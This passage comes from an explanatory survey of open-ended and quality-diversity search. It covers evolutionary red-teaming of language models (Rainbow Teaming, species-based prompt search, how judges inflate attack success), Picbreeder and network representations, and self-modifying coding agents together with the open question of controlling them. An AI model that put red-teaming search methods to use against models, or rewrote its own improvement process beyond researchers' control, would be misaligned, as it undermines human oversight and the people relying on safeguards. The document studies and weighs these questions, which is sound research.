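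Claude's answers all scored 0.4, so the search had no basis for selecting one candidate over another. Mitra does not conclude that the model would withstand a larger search. The study compares only target models, so it gives no evidence that this design finds more than another search method would. Every prompt also contained the same generic placeholder request, so the results provide little information about specific harms. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses a similar archive but draws its requests from a set of 400 harmful behaviors and makes the category of harm one of the archive's axes.

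Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, grouped similar prompts into species instead of using the grid, as NEAT does with networks, and used the species to choose parents. They compared two measures of similarity. One compares numerical representations of the prompts' meaning, and the other uses a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They also compared two ways of forming species, either around a leading member or by linking neighbors into chains.

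Each setup had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. In the median run, the 50 best prompts had an average score of 0.80 for both chaining setups, 0.69 and 0.63 for the leader-based ones, and 0.60 for a search without species. The runs varied too much to establish that chaining beats leaders. Variety among the best prompts declined in every setup, including those that formed species to counter this.

### What a full archive covers

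A full archive covers only the categories that someone chose for its axes. A model could have a serious weakness outside all ten of Rainbow Teaming's risk categories, and no empty cell in the grid would reveal it. The maze experiments also required choosing a descriptor, but position was an obvious choice there, and the designer has no equally obvious one here. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and propose that future versions discover them automatically. Wang and colleagues say their method accepts any set of categories, but they leave to future work how much the results depend on that choice. Using species avoids a fixed list, but the similarity measure then determines which differences count.

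New uses can also change what a cell needs to record. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps a grid of risk categories and styles for testing AI agents, which act through software tools. It evaluates the agent's sequence of tool actions because an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful.

Coverage also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. On Gemma-2-9B, the unimproved benchmark prompts that Wang and colleagues started from filled 12 percent of the cells, or about 18, but their QD-score was only 2.2. The average harmfulness in those cells was about 0.12, so most of them recorded attempts that failed. Empty cells are also hard to interpret. Mitra's archive stopped filling after about 20 generations, but many of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill, because prompts built from templates can take only certain lengths.

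### How much depends on the judge

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their evaluators on 100 answers. GPT-4 rated 66 percent of them unsafe, Llama Guard (a safety classifier) 77 percent, and four of the researchers 70 percent on average. The researchers agreed with one another 83 percent of the time and with GPT-4 81 percent of the time, which supports using GPT-4 in place of human raters for such answers. The evaluators disagreed much more when the search targeted 100 specific harmful behaviors from a benchmark instead of broad categories. Of 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard counted 66 as successful, while the classifier supplied with the benchmark counted 8.

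Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, isolated this effect by giving eight evaluators the same 1,040 answers from two models. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One evaluator rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another Llama-3, while the human labels showed little difference between the two. Those labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. Some came from different definitions of success, since one evaluator may count any answer that isn't a refusal while another counts only answers that could cause harm.

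Mitra's judge searches for phrases typical of refusals. A manual check of 50 answers put its error rate at about 12 percent, and Mitra notes that the judge cannot distinguish serious harm from trivial compliance.

A search makes a judge's errors worse because it selects for whatever the judge rewards, including its mistakes. Samvelyan and colleagues showed this by replacing their comparison judge with Llama Guard's numerical score. The success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4. Many prompts also reached the maximum score, after which the archive hardly changed. To address these problems, they had the judge compare pairs of answers and measured success with separate evaluators.

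Wang and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to this problem because a version of Llama Guard supplies both the training reward and the final harmfulness score. They had an independent model relabel the styles, and their method still beat GFlowNets on all three targets. But that check kept the original harmfulness scores, so it supports their claim about variety more than their claim about harm.

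Comparing success rates between papers is even riskier. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. A rate for the best prompt in each cell, after thousands of attempts, is a different quantity from a rate for single attempts. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harmful, check the evaluator against a small human-labeled sample, report the evaluator's exact settings, and consider using more than one evaluator.

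### One fault behind many prompts

Prompts in different cells may all exploit the same weakness. Rainbow Teaming uses a filter to reject prompts with similar wording. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the results were less informative because the search filled many cells with nearly the same prompt. A standard measure of overlap in wording, on which 1 means complete overlap, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

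The filter removes repeated wording but can't detect whether failures share a cause. Shelar and Desell point out that differently worded prompts may be functionally equivalent, and that their similarity measures don't establish whether two prompts produce different behavior. Although 70 of the highest-scoring prompts in one of their chaining setups belonged to no species, they covered only seven topics, and 34 matched the topic of a single starting prompt. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, species structure, variety of meaning and topic coverage together, because the number of species alone is a poor measure of variety.

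Fine-tuning could test more directly whether failures in different cells share a fault. If training a model on the failures in some cells also removed the failures in others, those cells probably shared one. Samvelyan and colleagues trained on all the cells at once, so their results cannot show whether the model had one widespread weakness or many small ones. The 39 percent success rate after retraining does show that repairing the failures from the first searches left others for a new search to find.

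## Picbreeder and the argument for open-ended search

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Unlike the maze experiments and Rainbow Teaming, it had no descriptor and no list of categories. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) dates the site from 2008 to about 2016 and uses a dataset of 9,758 pictures that users published there.

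A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and picked one or more as parents, and the site returned mutated offspring. After some rounds the visitor could publish a picture, and anyone else could continue breeding from it. Visitors sometimes had an aim, but the site as a whole had no overall goal. Its users started with abstract patterns and bred recognizable butterflies, cars and skulls.

Each picture comes from its own small neural network, called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network receives a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns the pixel's brightness or color. Running it once for every pixel draws the picture. The network's nodes compute functions such as sine, which repeats, and the Gaussian bell curve, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. A single Gaussian node near the input can therefore make everything computed from its output symmetric.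 NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, evolves these networks.

### Making the skull a target

One line of descent on Picbreeder passed through shapes resembling a crescent, a donut and a dish, and reached a skull after 74 generations. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same algorithm could find the skull again with the skull as its target. They used six Picbreeder images as targets, kept the site's networks and mutation code, and replaced human selection with a fitness function that measured resemblance to the target.

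The function compares two pictures feature by feature, using the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighboring pixels. If a feature has the value $c$ in the candidate and $t$ in the target, then

$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}, \qquad f = 1 - \bar{d}^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d$ over all features. A run succeeded if it passed a fitness of 0.75, which requires $\bar{d}$ to fall below 0.5. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

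| Target | Successful runs | Generations: re-evolved / original | Connections: re-evolved / original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 3,774 / 1 | 23.4 / 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 / 12 | 26.4 / 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 / 12 | 24 / 16 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – / 5 | – / 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – / 90 | – / 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – / 74 | – / 57 |

The fitness function itself worked. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simple pattern and left only the connection strengths to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They attributed the failures to deception. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalized them more.

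The generation counts exaggerate the contrast, because the 74 generations include only the skull's direct ancestors and leave out all the other breeding on Picbreeder. Human sessions averaged a little over 20 generations, so users saw roughly three million candidates in producing the 9,758 published pictures. One automated run examined up to 4.5 million. The two efforts were similar in size, though Picbreeder's produced thousands of pictures and each automated run was a search for just one.

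Woolley and Stanley also emphasize the larger networks. They argue that rewarding resemblance leads evolution to patch the picture piece by piece, and that each patch adds structure. But their results suggest that network size may have depended mostly on the settings and the length of the runs. The final networks they show have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, which is more than the crescent needed and far fewer than the skull's 57.

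Later work shows that some searches can reproduce Picbreeder images when given them as targets. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) found that quality-diversity search far outperformed objective-based search at this task. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can copy the skull almost perfectly. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, which provides much more information than a single fitness score.

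### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent's success allowed a cleaner comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley. They rewrote the skull network as an equivalent network with regular layers, then gave an identical architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Each node responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture, and the two networks can be compared node by node.

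In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is disorganized internally, and symmetry appears only at its output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the whole image.

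Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle features that should follow one rule, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. A unified factored representation has neither fault. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later features were built on that symmetry.

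They also suggest, more broadly, that language models may have the same fault, which would limit how well the models generalize and learn new things. There is much less evidence for this. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it used a different procedure for each group. GPT-4 did not make that mistake. Inconsistent answers fit the hypothesis, but they could have other causes. The direct comparison covers only a few small networks that each draw one picture.

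Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects catastrophic forgetting in practice, meaning the loss of old knowledge when a network trains on new data. They repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input, first toward a variation and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the part left out. For example, a well-organized network for $y=|x|$ uses one weight to set the slope on both sides, so training it toward $y=k|x|$ on only positive $x$ also gives the correct new slope for negative $x$. Networks with unified representations forgot substantially less on both this function and Picbreeder images. The advantage depended on choosing variations that suited the network's organization, and it could be lost even with a suitable variation if the change was too large.

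It is less clear whether producing such networks requires open-ended search. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its trainable weights, and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the symmetry returned. They also got more organized networks by removing nodes that duplicated others, provided the network had a suitable number of layers. At least part of Picbreeder's advantage therefore seems to come from the wiring its search produced.

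Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, went further in *Are UFOs Real?* by changing how networks are trained. A second network learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and the first is rewarded for making that activity easy to compress as well as for doing its task. Picture networks trained this way were visibly more regular. A small language-model-style network trained on division modulo 97 also learned the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. These results suggest that a suitable training penalty might do what Kumar and colleagues had thought might need an explicitly open-ended search.

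### The argument of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) uses Picbreeder as a main example in a much broader case against goals, which it extends to science funding, education and innovation generally. The argument can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually do not resemble it, so nobody can pick them out in advance.
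2. An objective rewards closeness to the goal, so it passes over those stepping stones.
3. A search that keeps results because they are new or interesting will keep some of them, without knowing where they lead.
4. Therefore such a search can reach further than one that aims at an ambitious goal, although nobody can say where it will arrive.

The first electronic computers, for example, used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio. Someone trying to build a computer centuries earlier would have had no reason to start by inventing vacuum tubes.

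The argument depends heavily on the word "interesting". Most new things lead to nothing useful, and the maze without outer walls showed how easily a search can collect them. A search that keeps everything new would need some way to find the useful stepping stones, and the premises do not provide one.

One common objection is that novelty is itself an objective. In one sense it is, because the algorithm scores candidates for novelty and keeps the highest. But Woolley and Stanley specify "a priori" objectives, meaning targets fixed before the search begins. Novelty has no such target, because what counts as new keeps changing. The objection is a fair criticism of the slogan of searching without objectives, but it doesn't weaken the case against rewarding closeness to a fixed goal.

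Selection bias is a more serious worry. Famous discoveries are remembered because they worked, and nobody has counted the aimless projects that produced nothing. The skull raises the same problem, since Woolley and Stanley chose it after it had appeared. They concede that NEAT found it only once, and that even a person trying to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail. They reply that the real result is Picbreeder's steady production of interesting images, of which the skull is only one. That is a fair answer for Picbreeder, whose archive preserves thousands of pictures. The history of technology has no comparable archive, so the book's historical examples can illustrate the argument but can't establish how often undirected work succeeds.

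### Whose taste?

People also brought their taste to Picbreeder. They recognized faces, liked symmetry and could see promise in a shape that no fitness function would reward. Woolley and Stanley answer that users who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating, so its discoveries did not come from human foresight. This rules out planning but not taste, since a user who can't plan the steps to a skull may still be very good at choosing which of 15 images to keep.

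Earle and colleagues tested this by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its users with AI models that can read images. Their main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, with six repeats of 2,000 sessions for each setting. With the default settings, the archives filled with dozens of slight variations on the same forms. These archives scored 0.614 for visual variety, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 when every choice was random.

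Giving the model 1,000 different personality prompts raised visual variety to 0.665. Variety of meaning, measured from captions, reached 0.734, slightly above the human figure of 0.730. However, 10 to 20 percent of the pictures in archives with many personalities were uninterpretable patterns, which probably inflated the caption-based score because the model could caption them in many different ways. Earle and colleagues thought the human archive still looked more diverse and more refined.

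The rebuilt site also produced a skull. According to the project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, changing the weights of the network that draws it gives smoother and more skull-like results than in the network trained by gradient descent, but without the clear control over single features found in the human-bred network. This is only one skull, but it suggests that breeding without a target helps to organize a network, and that human choices help further. So in Picbreeder, taste seems to be a large part of what separates useful novelty from other novelty.

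### How far the argument reaches

Many goals can be reached by pursuing them directly. Fitness-based search solved the medium maze every time, and AlphaEvolve found its matrix method while optimizing a fixed score. Stanley and Lehman direct their argument at ambitious goals, and Woolley and Stanley accept that the drawbacks of an objective may not matter for simple problems in the short run. But it is hard to know beforehand which goals are too ambitious for direct search. If the only sign is that direct search has failed, the argument explains failures well but gives little help in choosing a method.

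Lehman and Stanley warned in 2011 against taking their results to mean that novelty search is "better". *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) similarly treats the Picbreeder experiment as only a hint that objective-based search misses opportunities when used alone. More recently, *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports solving deceptive problems by selecting on many objectives at once, without explicitly maintaining diversity.

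Vendrov asked on the forum LessWrong whether the argument means that novelty-seeking processes will beat agents with stable goals. A reply pointed out that the argument concerns searches that cannot plan ahead, and that a goal-directed agent has its own reason to seek novelty, since what it learns may be useful later. A robot with a map of the maze would take the detour. But planning requires some idea of what lies ahead, so the argument is strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. In Picbreeder, a planner could not have foreseen the skull from the crescent or the donut.

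### Defining open-endedness

Researchers who want to use these ideas in AI have mostly kept novelty and added a filter. Jeff Clune, who developed MAP-Elites with Mouret, argued in 2019 that novelty alone is unlikely to be enough. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) includes a filter in its definition of open-endedness, which requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to a given observer.

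Suppose the observer has seen everything up to time $t$ and tries to predict what the system will produce at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the expected error. The system is novel if, whatever $t$ and $T$ are, some still later product is harder to predict:

$$\exists\, T' > T:\quad \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict:

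$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

Television static fails the learnability test because watching it for hours doesn't help a viewer predict the next frame. A repeating cartoon stops being novel once the viewer knows it. Picbreeder passes both tests for as long as its pictures keep surprising people in ways they can come to understand.

Whether a system is open-ended under this definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and note that the definition becomes measurable once someone chooses a particular observer, which could be a person or a language model. The choice matters because in the rebuilt Picbreeder, the model assigned distinct meanings to patterns that people saw as noise. A system could also meet the definition by continuing to produce novel and learnable results without ever reaching large parts of what is possible.

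### AI systems that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., 2025) applies the stepping-stone idea to coding agents, which are language models with tools to edit and run software. Its name comes partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

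It keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the offspring on coding problems and keeps those that still work and can edit code. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore stay in the archive and become the ancestor of a much better one.

The agents' score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version that kept no archive and always built on its latest agent did worse. This supports keeping stepping stones but not abandoning objectives, because the benchmark score still influenced which agents became parents.

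*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of several successors, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how much an agent's whole line of descent could improve. This is close to Kistemaker and Whiteson's idea that a candidate's value lies in what its descendants can become.

Companies have also taken up the approach. Recursive, launched in May 2026, aims to build self-improving AI through open-ended algorithms. In June 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and described its goal as open-ended systems that improve themselves collectively.

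### Can anyone control a system built to surprise?

Lehman and Clune raised the safety problem themselves before any of these systems existed. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether people can predictably control an open-ended system's creativity without losing what makes it useful. Tight limits may remove the unexpected stepping stones, but loose ones may allow results nobody wanted.

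Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, add that a constraint written for what a system does today may not fit what it does after many rounds of change, so someone has to keep revising it. They also argue that the usual framing of AI alignment doesn't apply well to open-ended systems. It assumes a designer who specifies an objective and then checks whether the system pursues it, but an open-ended system's objectives may shift over time, and its behavior may emerge from many interacting agents and tools, with no single place to inspect.

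Hughes and colleagues' definition makes part of this worry precise. Its novelty condition requires that, however much an observer has seen, some future product will be harder to predict than the ones before it. Its learnability condition is somewhat reassuring, because forecasts of any given product improve as it gets closer, but they may not become good enough in time to prevent harm.

Hughes and colleagues reply that researchers should pursue safety alongside open-endedness, while Sheth and colleagues want safety settled before deployment. Their disagreement is largely about order, and it depends on whether people can learn to control such systems without first building fairly capable ones. Researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments at low risk, which favors working on both together. That argument weakens as the systems become more capable or gain access to the outside world.

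Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments in isolated environments with human oversight. Their agents could rewrite their own code but not the process that maintained the archive and chose parents, so that process stayed under the researchers' control. They left making it modifiable to future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that already let agents edit the procedure they use to improve themselves.
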